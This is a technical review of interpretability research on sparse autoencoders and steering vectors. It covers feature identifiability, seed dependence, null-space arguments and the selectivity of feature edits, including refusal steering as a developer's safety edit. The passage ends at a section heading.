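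The algorithm adds a small network on top of the last layer, which compresses each activation into a few coordinates. Training has two goals. The first is that a linear predictor can predict the class of behaviour from the coordinates. For the second, the algorithm picks a candidate change in a single coordinate for each pair of classes, samples examples from both classes, and rewards the network if some pair of examples differs by just that change. Together, the candidate changes must cover every coordinate. The second goal uses near-counterfactuals that occur naturally in the data, so nobody has to write them. Goyal and colleagues prove that the first goal alone recovers the concepts up to a linear mixture and a constant, and that both goals together recover them up to order and scale.

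The recovery test used real biographies with simulated answers, so the sparsity assumption held by design. With Llama-3.1-8B, the full method reached an MCC of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for prediction alone and 0.51 for SAE features. The size of the added network was chosen by how well it separated the true factors on validation data, which a developer without labels couldn't do.

In a case study, Goyal and colleagues applied the method to real refusals. They took 500 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones, and 500 that only sound harmful, and sorted them into three classes by how likely Llama-3.1-8B was to refuse. They gave the algorithm these classes but not the harmfulness labels. When they plotted the two learned coordinates, the three groups of prompts lined up with the axes, and they interpret the coordinates as harmfulness and topic. Without the second training goal, the groups separated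 but not along the axes. Results for Qwen-7B were similar.

The plots are encouraging because refusal is a behaviour that developers want to edit, but no one can score them against true factors. The three groups also came from different benchmarks, so a coordinate could partly represent the style of a benchmark. Goyal and colleagues did not test the coordinates on prompts from other sources, and they leave steering to future work. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) presents another method with a proof of identifiability. The method models how concepts influence one another within and across tokens, but the paper also leaves alignment interventions to future work.

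### Different seeds, different features

Ordinary SAEs have no such guarantee. If the data and the training objective determined the features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. They matched the features of one SAE to those of another in the way that maximized the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

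SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, SAEs with about 32,000 features shared 42%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a given Pythia SAE appeared in none of the others. Agreement fell with SAE size and rose with longer training. It was also higher for an older design, which penalizes the total strength of the active features instead of keeping a fixed number of them. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement between smaller SAEs of that design trained on GPT-2.

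A feature can be easy to interpret even if another SAE trained on the same data doesn't learn it. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted the feature's activity well in an automated test. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

Different SAE training runs may find different features because the model has far more true features than one SAE can hold, so each run finds a different but valid selection. Or there may be no unique set to find, and each run divides the same space differently. Paulo and Belrose lean towards the second explanation, and recommend treating SAE features as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Under either explanation, a developer who finds a clear "refusal" feature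 can't conclude that the data uniquely determined it. An edit that uses the feature may still work, since it adds a particular direction to the activations whether or not another SAE would have found it, but the developer would have to test it.

Training several SAEs with different seeds takes little compute and helps find features that depend on chance. Joshi and colleagues use agreement between seeds to choose the settings of their method, including how sparse to make the changes.

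## Does a steering vector's effect on behaviour identify a unique direction?

A steering vector's effect on behaviour doesn't identify a unique direction. This matters because SAEs find different features from different random seeds, so a developer might rely on behaviour instead. If adding a vector v makes the model refuse, the developer might infer that v points along whatever the model uses to decide on refusal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this inference fails because infinitely many other vectors would have the same effect. However, their proof needs an assumption they don't list, and their experiments support less than they claim.

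### The null-space argument

Take one prompt and one layer, and let o be the model's logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities for the next token. For small α, steering changes them by approximately

o(h + αv) − o(h) ≈ αJv

J is another Jacobian. This one records how fast each logit changes as each coordinate of the activation changes. The null space of J is the set of vectors n for which Jn = 0. Adding one of them to v makes no difference to the approximation:

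J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

Any multiple of n works too, so a single nonzero n gives infinitely many vectors with the same first-order effect. These vectors can point in very different directions. For example, if J has the single row (1, 0, 0), the perpendicular vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) have the same first-order effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath list three assumptions:

1. The later layers are smooth enough to have a Jacobian almost everywhere.
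2. The prompts are varied enough that different levels of the trait produce distinguishable activations.
3. J has rank at least one, so steering can affect the output.

None of these guarantees that a nonzero n exists. A language model usually has many more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in an activation, so J could have full rank, in which case every direction would change some logit. In their appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that the argument requires a null space of at least one dimension, which they expect to exist because the outputs of large models tend to vary in relatively few dimensions.

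Venkatesh and Kurapath's second argument applies even without a null space. If we multiply a layer's activations by an invertible matrix A and adjust the next layer to undo it, adding Av to the new activations has the same effect as adding v to the original ones. But the two vectors then steer networks with different weights, and Venkatesh and Kurapath concede that nobody can exploit this symmetry in a model with fixed weights.

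The proof also covers only small changes. Suppose an output equals h₁ + h₂² and the activation is (0, 0). At that point, J = (1, 0), so (0, 3) is in the null space, but adding it to the activation raises the output by 9.

### Weak directions are not null directions

There is good evidence that models respond much more to some directions than to others. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 texts and multiplied them to see how a small change at one layer affects the final activation. They summarized each product by its effective rank, a count of directions that gives little weight to weak ones. The effective rank was about 436 out of 4,096 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole stack. Most small changes to an early activation therefore have little effect on the final one.

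But a direction with one hundredth of the usual effect is not in the null space, because a vector a hundred times as long in that direction will have the usual effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the rank of J from how activations vary across prompts, without computing J itself. They got 57 dimensions for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 for Qwen2.5-3B, and they put the null space at 86–94% of the activation space. But those ranks would imply 99% for Llama and 93% for Qwen. More seriously, the variance of activations doesn't measure how later layers respond to them. Activations could vary widely along a coordinate that has no effect on later layers, and only slightly along one that those layers amplify tenfold.

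Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, prove that a direction with a strong average effect on the final layer can account for arbitrarily little of the variance in activations. Experiments suggest that this happens in practice. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), trained steering vectors had only 1–2% of their squared length in the subspace spanned by the tenth of directions with the highest variance, where a random vector would have about 10%. Scrambling a part of the activation made up of many low-variance directions immediately changed the model's behaviour in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026). So Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate probably counts as null many directions that do affect the output.

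### Adding random vectors

To test the prediction, Venkatesh and Kurapath built steering vectors for five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness). Each was a difference of means over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a request for a professional email and a request for a text to a friend. They added random vectors perpendicular to v and compared trait scores for text generated with and without them. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. It averaged 0.119 in one model and 0.131 in the other, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect.

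We would expect roughly this result even if J had no null space. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's component along any chosen direction is typically 1/√4096, or 1/64, of its length. If a trait depends on one direction and half of v's length lies along it, a random vector as long as v changes the trait only about 3% as much as v does. The trait score is a single number, so it can barely move even if the addition changes thousands of logits. In the paper's measurements, an orthogonal addition moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath compare steering to a steady wind and the random addition to turbulence, which may be equally strong but pushes the trait in no consistent direction. This reasonably explains the scores, but it differs from the null-space argument, under which the logits would not change at all.

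Other research helps explain why random additions do so little. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes "activation plateaus", regions where a small change to an activation has little effect downstream, and finds that changes in some directions have less effect than changes in others. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) finds that, from layer 3 of GPT-2 onward, the output is more sensitive to changes along the differences between real activations than to changes in random directions. A steering vector is an average of such differences, so it should have more effect than a random vector of the same length.

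A small d is also informative only if steering had a substantial effect. If v raised formality by only 0.15 standard deviations over the unsteered model, a difference of 0.12 between v and its altered version would be 80% of that effect.

An earlier version of the paper, which tested formality, politeness and humor, gives reason to worry about this. Venkatesh and Kurapath also steered with the random vectors alone and reported 95–100% of the original vector's effect. If the random vectors lay mostly in the null space, they should have done almost nothing alone. Either random vectors steer about as well as v, or steering hardly changed the scores. The second explanation is more plausible, because random vectors usually have no coherent effect. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), random directions scaled like real SAE features often changed the text visibly, but 69–85% of them, depending on the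 layer, did not affect enough groups of prompts consistently to count as distinct. For real features the figure was 21–26%. None of the random directions reproduced the features that made the model adopt its assistant persona.

The same worry applies to a comparison of vectors from two extraction methods, whose cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Even vectors with a similarity of −0.54, which point in substantially opposite directions, could have identical effects if their visible parts were the same and their invisible parts were opposed. If the vectors were equally long, the invisible part of each would have to be about 1.8 times as long as the visible part. That is possible, but the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, so we need to know how far each one moved the score from its unsteered level.

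The earlier version also varied the steering strength α from 0 to 2 and found that the formality scores for v and the altered vector never differed by more than 0.023. The scores must agree at α = 0, where neither vector has any effect. Agreement at higher strengths is informative only if the scores rise clearly above their value at α = 0.

### Do the tests involve a shift?

In the earlier version, Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the comparison on standard prompts, new topics (such as medicine and law), new genres (such as tweets and academic writing), and prompts about refusals and ethical dilemmas. Across 24 combinations of model, trait and setting, d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, with a mean of 0.35. They interpret this as approximate equivalence that persists under distribution shift. But the mean is more than three times the values for the two models in the main test (0.08 and 0.10), and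 even standard prompts gave 0.29 to 0.37 in Llama. In the current version, d reached about 0.7 for two traits on standard prompts, which is hard to call equivalence.

Their stated procedure also extracts a new vector in each setting and tests it there. This checks whether the method gives similar results across settings, not whether a vector built from one kind of prompt keeps working on another. Their discussion does mention carrying vectors from one setting to another, but a developer can learn little from the experiments about whether an existing edit will survive a shift.

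### Different vectors that do work

Vectors with a clear effect provide better evidence that the direction is not unique. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) used tasks in which a model had to treat a code name such as "City 12345" as London. One can train a steering vector for this, or compute one by subtracting the activation for the code name from the activation for London. In early layers, both vectors worked well on the test set, but their cosine similarity was very low. Vectors trained from different random seeds also had low similarity with one another.

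Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether steering could make models' written reasoning reflect what had influenced their answers. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets had moderate cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering had no effect on behaviour. Elsewhere in the study, a vector that aligned with none of the others still transferred to another dataset. But that vector came from a very early layer, so its lack of alignment is hard to interpret, because different layers can represent the same concept along different directions.

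A method for computing a steering vector can give a stable direction even though behaviour doesn't determine a unique one. Braun compared difference-of-means vectors from samples of various sizes with a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations. For most of the 36 datasets, 100 pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.9. This stability comes from the activations and the formula, which determine the direction without any measurement of behaviour. The direction can still be wrong. In the pathogen example, more data from the same source would only bring the developer closer to (1, 0.8), the mixture of topic and vocabulary.

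For the same reason, the null-space argument doesn't contradict the theorems about sparse shift autoencoders. Those theorems use differences between activations, which contain information that the model's output may not.

### Equivalent vectors can separate on new prompts

J depends on the activation, so it changes from prompt to prompt. Two vectors are equivalent on a set of prompts, to first order, only if their difference lies in the null space of J for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that prompts mostly share a null space because the model's weights determine it, but the weights alone don't determine J. If J had rank 57 on every prompt but responded to 57 new directions each time, 72 prompts would cover all 4,096 dimensions and leave no common null space.

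The ambiguity is harder to remove when a developer measures only one score per prompt, such as the probability of refusal. Each score has one gradient, so 100 prompts impose at most 100 linear conditions on a vector with 4,096 coordinates. The developer could therefore change the vector along at least 3,996 dimensions without changing any of the 100 scores to first order. This is true even if the Jacobian is not low-rank and no null space is common to all possible prompts. However, a change that leaves these 100 scores the same may alter the score on another prompt.

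For example, suppose J = (1, 0, 0) on all the developer's prompts. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) both have an effect of 1, so no test on those prompts could distinguish them. If new prompts make J = (1, 0, 0.2), the first vector still has an effect of 1, but the second has an effect of 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2. If J becomes (1, 0, −0.2), the second vector's effect falls to zero. A refusal edit that used the second vector could cause far too many refusals in one new setting and have no effect in another, even though it had passed the same tests as an edit that used the first.

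The difference arises because the second vector has a large component that the old prompts did not test. If J changes by a vector of length ε, the effect of (1, 0, 0) can change by at most ε, while the effect of (1, 0, 5) can change by up to 5.1ε. A developer who knows nothing about how J will change therefore has some reason to prefer the shortest vector that passes the same tests. But that vector may not match a concept, and which vector is shortest depends on the units of the coordinates.

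Steering vectors fitted to a single example are an extreme case, because one example leaves much of a vector's direction undetermined. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that these vectors vary widely in how well they work on other inputs.

Control can still succeed without a unique direction. If the third coordinate also has no effect on behaviour for the new prompts, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) transfer equally well, and the developer doesn't need to know which one, if either, represents a concept. Ostrow and colleagues measure this kind of stability by applying the same small change in many contexts and dividing the length of the average response by the average length of the responses. The result is 1 if the response is identical in every context and 0 if the responses cancel out. In four open models, directions chosen by averaging Jacobians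 were more consistent on held-out text than random directions were. They did not test safety edits, but a developer could apply the same measure to a refusal vector, using prompts from the settings where the edit has to work.

A unique direction wouldn't guarantee that the edit transfers either. Even if (1, 0, 0) were the only correct direction for refusal, the edit would lose 80% of its effect on prompts where J became (0.2, 0, 0).

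## Does editing a separated feature change only one concept?

An edit can also fail by changing more than the intended concept. When a developer sets one SAE feature to a new value, that feature can influence several concepts in the later layers, which turn the whole activation into an output. This can happen even though the other features keep their values and the edit seems to satisfy the assumption that it moves only one feature. To find out how selective an edit is, a developer has to check both the concept that should have changed and the concepts that should have stayed the same.

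### Features that look separate

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran this check on short English sentences generated by a grammar they wrote. Each sentence has known values for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. They could raise the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in the training data from 0 to 1 by including extra positive sentences about science.

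They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B without changing the models' weights, then trained several kinds of SAE on the activations. A ReLU SAE penalizes the total strength of the active features, and a Top-K SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest. A third kind, SpADE, makes weaker assumptions about how the model arranges concepts. They also trained sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between texts, and linear probes, which learn from the labels.

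By correlation, the features looked good. On test sentences whose concepts were uncorrelated, the probes matched the concepts best until the training correlation reached 0.9, and the sparse shift and Top-K SAEs did best among the methods without labels. Two further scores showed where the SAEs fell short. Both start from a table of how much each feature contributes to predicting each concept:

- Disentanglement describes a feature. It is 1 if the feature helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. With four concepts, a feature that contributes equally to two and nothing to the others scores 0.5.
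- Completeness describes a concept. It is 1 if a single feature does all the work of predicting the concept and 0 if every feature contributes equally.

For every kind of SAE, disentanglement was high, meaning that most features carried information about one concept, but completeness was low, meaning that each concept was spread over many features. For most of the SAEs, it took about ten features to predict the concepts nearly as well as the whole activation did. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective, and thought that if it failed, it would be by changing the target concept too little.

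### Steering them changes several concepts

For each concept value, such as "science" or "past", they found the feature whose activity correlated with it most and set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data. A probe at the model's last layer then measured how far the log-odds of every concept value had moved. They summarized the results with two ratios:

selectivity of a feature = |change in its target| / (sum of |changes| in the values of all other concepts)

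independence of a concept = |change when steering its own feature| / (sum of |changes| when steering the features of other concepts)

Selectivity is low when one feature changes many concepts, and independence is low when many features change one concept. Both are ratios that can exceed 1. Neither counts other values of the same concept, since making a text more about science should make it less about fantasy.

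The table gives selectivity for three kinds of SAE, with the score of the most selective feature in brackets.

| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
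| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

A selectivity of 0.3 means that the unwanted changes add up to about three times the intended one. Suppose steering towards positive sentiment raises its log-odds by 3. If the log-odds of the two voices and two tenses each change by 1 and those of the four domains each change by 1.5, the unwanted changes total 10, and selectivity is 3/10. No single side effect is more than half the size of the intended effect, so the edit still mainly changes sentiment. The total also counts some changes twice, because a shift in tense usually raises one tense and lowers the other. Even so, the best feature's intended effect was larger than its combined side effects in only two of the twelve conditions. Mean independence was similarly low, between 0.23 and 0.76.

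These numbers come from probes, not from text written by the steered model. The probes were nearly perfect on ordinary activations and performed at chance on concepts they had not been trained to predict, so they were not confusing the concepts before steering. But setting a feature to five times its natural maximum takes the activation well outside the range on which the probes were tested. It would help to know how much adding a random vector of the same length changes the probes' outputs.

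Training features on more correlated data did not consistently make them less selective. When the training correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, mean selectivity fell in two of the six comparisons and rose in the other four. This is evidence about one kind of shift, in which features come from data with one set of correlations and have to match concepts in data with another. Mueller and colleagues did not test whether an edit that was selective on one kind of sentence stayed selective on a different kind.

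Some side effects are appropriate in ordinary text, because concepts there influence one another. The grammar can combine its concepts freely, so steering one should not change another. But in the pathogen example, changing the topic should also change the vocabulary. A developer who makes a model refuse more often should expect shorter replies, but not worse arithmetic. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards one concept also shifted others, and the distance between two concepts on a learned map partly predicted how much steering one shifted the other (a correlation of 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for story themes).

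### Effects that add up

Mueller and colleagues tested whether the features were unselective because they interfered with each other inside the model. They steered two features separately, added the two effects on a concept, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. They call two features disjoint if the sum and the joint effect agree. The agreement was almost exact, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every condition, including those with a training correlation of 0.9.

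Evidence that two features don't interact doesn't show that either of them affects only one concept. Suppose steering the science feature raises the log-odds of science by 3 and of positive sentiment by 2, while steering the positive feature raises them by 1 and 4. If steering both raises them by 4 and 6, the features are perfectly disjoint because their effects add, although each is unselective because it changes both concepts.

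Additive effects have a practical use that the paper doesn't explore. If effects are also proportional to strength, a developer could combine two unselective features into one selective edit. Applying 1.2 times the science edit and −0.6 times the positive edit would raise science by 3.6 − 0.6 = 3 and positive sentiment by 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. But the correction depends on having measured all four effects. If the science feature raised positive sentiment by 3 on new prompts instead of 2, the combined edit would raise it by 1.2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that disjointness makes behaviour predictable even on unfamiliar data. It does make the combined effect of two edits predictable once someone has measured each edit on that data, but it doesn't predict the effect of either one alone.

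### Detecting a concept and controlling it

Mueller and colleagues chose features by their activity, which shows that a feature detects a concept in the input. A different feature may control whether the concept appears in the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores features for each role. For every feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if the model converted it directly into next-token scores. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much the probability of the best-ranked token on the list rose, reducing the score if that token ranked low.

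One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 responds to the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Among 6,800 randomly chosen features from two sizes of Gemma-2, few scored highly on both measures. Features with high input scores were common in the first half of the network and those with high output scores in the last third, while features in the middle tended to score low on both.

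Discarding features with low output scores improved steering in Gemma-2-9B. The average score on AxBench, a benchmark that grades whether steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows instructions, rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their results with the lower SAE scores in the AxBench paper (0.19 and 0.14). Compared with their own unfiltered features, the improvement was 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

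If a developer looks for features that are active on harmful prompts, the feature that best detects harmful intent may have little influence on refusal. The output score is also easier to apply to some concepts than to others. A feature that controls refusal could promote a recognizable list of tokens, because refusals tend to begin with characteristic words, but there is no such list for harmful intent.

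A toy experiment shows that an SAE feature can control a concept it doesn't detect. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to store 32 known factors in 8 dimensions, then trained SAEs on its activations. To save space, the network sometimes put two factors at opposite ends of the same line. The SAE represented such a line with one feature, which could be active only on the positive side. The feature's direction matched both factors almost perfectly, but the feature was never active for the one on the negative side. Removing the feature therefore didn't affect that factor, but pushing activations backwards along the feature's direction produced it cleanly. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 factors that the network had stored well were undetectable in this way. A test on GPT-2 found one such case among seven matched concepts, too few to say how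 common the problem is in language models.

The gap between detecting and controlling a concept does not seem to explain poor selectivity, because choosing features by their effects did not fix it. Mueller and colleagues repeated their steering experiment with the features that had the largest estimated effect on each concept's probe. The effects were much larger, but selectivity was slightly lower. This makes sense, because the method selects for a large effect on the target and does not penalize effects on anything else. O'Brien and colleagues' refusal feature had the same problem. Steering with it clearly controlled refusal but also badly damaged the model's performance in mathematics.

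The low completeness scores also suggest a problem for editing. If ten features share a concept, editing one of them changes only part of the concept, and a developer may compensate by changing that feature far too much. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering works poorly when it uses only the features with the highest correlation scores, and suggests adding related features that carry other parts of the concept.

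### Making the features nearly orthogonal

Miller and colleagues apply ICM to a model's features. They try to prevent side effects by training the SAE with an added penalty on overlapping directions.

In this theory, an activation is a sum of feature directions of length one, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature's strength. If a developer raises the strength of feature j by δ, the reading for an unedited feature k changes by δ times the cosine of the angle between their directions. With a cosine of 0.1, raising feature j by 10 raises the reading for feature k by 1.

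The theorem limits how far this crosstalk can distort the output. Let Y be the next-token probabilities if every reading were exact, and Ŷ the probabilities with crosstalk, both after the edit. Averaged over all d features that one could edit,

E‖Y − Ŷ‖² ≤ ½‖A‖² E‖(G − I)Z‖² + ½‖A‖² δ² (d − 1)μ

Z lists the strengths before the edit, G is the table of cosines between features, and I is the same table for orthogonal features. The matrix A converts strengths into token scores, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The self-coherence μ is the average squared cosine over all pairs of different features. The first term covers crosstalk from before the edit, and the second covers crosstalk the edit adds.

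The proof starts with the change that crosstalk makes to the token scores, which is A(G − I) times the edited list of strengths. Converting scores into probabilities at least halves any difference, which limits the change in the output. Squaring this limit and separating the original strengths from the edit gives the two terms.

Even if both terms were zero, an edit could still change several concepts. Orthogonality can remove crosstalk between features, but not side effects from how later layers use a single feature. The theorem compares the model with an ideal that has the same A, and A may connect one feature to many outputs. Suppose the science feature is orthogonal to every other feature, but A maps it to higher scores for both scientific and cheerful words. Then Y and Ŷ match exactly, but editing the feature still changes the scores of both kinds of words.

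### Does the theorem limit anything in a real SAE?

Miller and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 features in Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. So many directions can't all be perpendicular, and an inequality that Lloyd Welch published in 1974 gives the least overlap they can have. For d unit vectors in m dimensions, the squared cosines over all d² ordered pairs, including each vector with itself, add up to at least d²/m. The d pairs of a vector with itself contribute d. Removing them and dividing by d gives

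(d − 1)μ ≥ d/m − 1 = 65,536/2,304 − 1 ≈ 27.4

The left side of the theorem can't exceed 2, the largest possible squared distance between two lists of probabilities, which occurs only when each list puts all its probability on a different token. If ‖A‖ and δ are both 1, the second term of the bound alone is at least ½ × 27.4 = 13.7. The theorem is then true but gives a developer no information, because the left side would be below 13.7 whatever the edit did.

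The bound is informative only if its right side is below 2. Even without the first term, this requires ‖A‖ × δ to be less than about 0.38. The first term makes the condition much stricter. Under Miller and colleagues' simplifying assumptions, with 20 active features of variance 1 and δ = 1, ‖A‖ would have to be below about 0.08. In their experiments, they inserted features at a strength of 200, so the bound would be informative there only if the outputs were extremely insensitive to the features.

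The bound is more informative when there are few features per dimension. Miller and colleagues give a numerical example with 12 features in 8 dimensions, where the minimum for (d − 1)μ is 0.5. Less overlap led to a smaller mismatch there, although the bound was well above the measured values. Edits in the large SAE may still cause only small distortions, even though the bound is uninformative for it. That SAE keeps only its 20 strongest features for each token, which discards most small amounts of crosstalk, and the theorem doesn't include this step.

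By the same calculation, a penalty can reduce overlap only slightly below that of random directions. The squared cosine of two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so (d − 1)μ would be about 28.4 for 65,536 random directions, and the theoretical minimum is only 3.5% lower. A penalty can therefore help mainly by breaking up clusters of features that overlap far more than random directions would.

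### Swapping names in word problems

The experiments provide better evidence than the theorem. Miller and colleagues trained the SAE further on mathematics problems, using either no penalty or one of three penalty strengths. They then inserted it after layer 13 of the model's 26, froze the feature directions, and fine-tuned the rest of the model. This is a much larger change than a safety edit, since the developer has to retrain the model before making any edits.

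One experiment used 12 features that each represented a man's first name, and 30 word problems from GSM8K, such as one about how many pages Mike writes in a year. Each edit switched off the feature for the original name and inserted the feature for another, giving 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on the problems didn't change significantly. The rate of correct names rose with each increase in the penalty, and was also higher with the penalty in a smaller test on Llama 3.2 1B.

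This improves control, but the new name was still missing from a quarter of the answers. The experiment also provides little evidence of isolation because, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, the name doesn't affect the sum. Twice 12 pages is 24 pages whether Mike or Jacob writes them, so a correct answer shows only that the edit did not badly disrupt the arithmetic. A harder test would edit something the calculation depends on, such as replacing "twice" with "three times", and check that the answer changed correctly while the names stayed the same.

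Two other measures come closer to capturing side effects. One is the share of the original answer's tokens that the edited answer keeps in the same order. The other is the difference between the sets of features the model uses in the two answers, where 0 means no difference.

| Penalty | Share of text preserved | Difference in features used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
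| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The two intermediate penalties were worse than none on both measures, and the strongest was only slightly better. Overlap fell at every step, so if less overlap steadily reduced side effects, we would expect steady improvement. Results on other concepts were also mixed. In animal swaps, the strongest penalty raised the share of preserved text from 0.761 to 0.819, but in place swaps the share barely changed. The SAE also used only about two thirds as many features with the strongest penalty as with none, so some of the benefit may come from having fewer features to confuse rather than from the angles between them.

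Together with the grammar study, these results suggest that separating features geometrically makes edits somewhat more effective but not reliably selective. Neither study tests the other's claim directly. Measuring selectivity on the grammar's labelled concepts, with and without the overlap penalty, would be a direct test. Miller and colleagues also did not test a distribution shift. They trained on problems derived from GSM8K's training set and made their edits on GSM8K problems, so the higher rate of correct names is not evidence about other kinds of text.

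One of their examples suggests that a feature's effect depends on its context. They replaced the feature for Mike with one that normally responds to aquariums and fish tanks. The model then solved the problem correctly, but with Aquaman writing the letters instead of Mike.

### Overlap matters when features are active together

A penalty on all overlap treats every pair of features alike. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that this is a mistake, because overlap has no effect on a text in which only one of the two features is active. They define the effective interference between two features as

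I = (cosine between the directions) × (average product of their strengths)

The average product is the share of cases in which both features are active, multiplied by the average product of their strengths in those cases. Suppose features for harmful intent and medical vocabulary have a cosine of 0.3 and are both active in 1% of prompts, where the product of their strengths averages 4. Their effective interference is 0.3 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.012. If the model is later deployed in a hospital, where both are active in 20% of prompts, their interference rises to 0.24. A correlation shift can therefore increase interference even when the SAE's feature directions stay fixed.

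Effective interference is easy to misapply to edits because it describes how features combine when an SAE rebuilds ordinary activations. Costa and Tolooshams, who measure it, caution that it doesn't determine whether behaviour gets better or worse. An edit may also activate a feature in prompts where it would normally be inactive, alongside features it has never appeared with, so overlap that was harmless in ordinary text could cause problems.

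Overlap may even help an edit reach its target. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how hard they had to push each of many SAE features to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with many close neighbours tended to need smaller pushes. The correlation between crowding and the required push was −0.55 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers suggest that pushing a crowded feature also pushes neighbours that promote refusal. If so, the developer would have to push harder after making the features more orthogonal. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, so their results don't show whether crowded or isolated features give more selective edits.

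Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured the side effects of steering 300 features in each of four models. In GPT-2-small, steering a more crowded feature tended to disturb more features at a later layer (a correlation of 0.47). But in Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the best predictor of this disturbance was how strongly the feature directly affects next-token scores. A developer therefore can't assume that a predictor that works in one model will work in another.

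Duan also measured how consistent each feature's effect was across contexts, using the cosine between its effect on next-token scores in one context and its average effect. A value of 1 means the effect always has the same direction or exactly the opposite one. Features that Duan's method selected for clean effects averaged 0.88 in Pythia-70M and 0.61 in GPT-2-small, but only 0.22 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17 in Gemma-2-2B. In the two larger models, adding the same vector changed next-token scores in very different ways from one passage to the next, even though all of them came from Wikipedia.

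## Does refusal steering work on prompts unlike those it was built from?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues traced refusal in chat models to one direction that they could add or remove. If that direction controls refusal on all prompts, a vector built from English chat prompts should work on other kinds too. In later experiments, such a vector often raises refusals in new settings, but it usually raises refusals of harmless requests as well, and the strength it needs can change with the language.

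### Steering under a changed prompt

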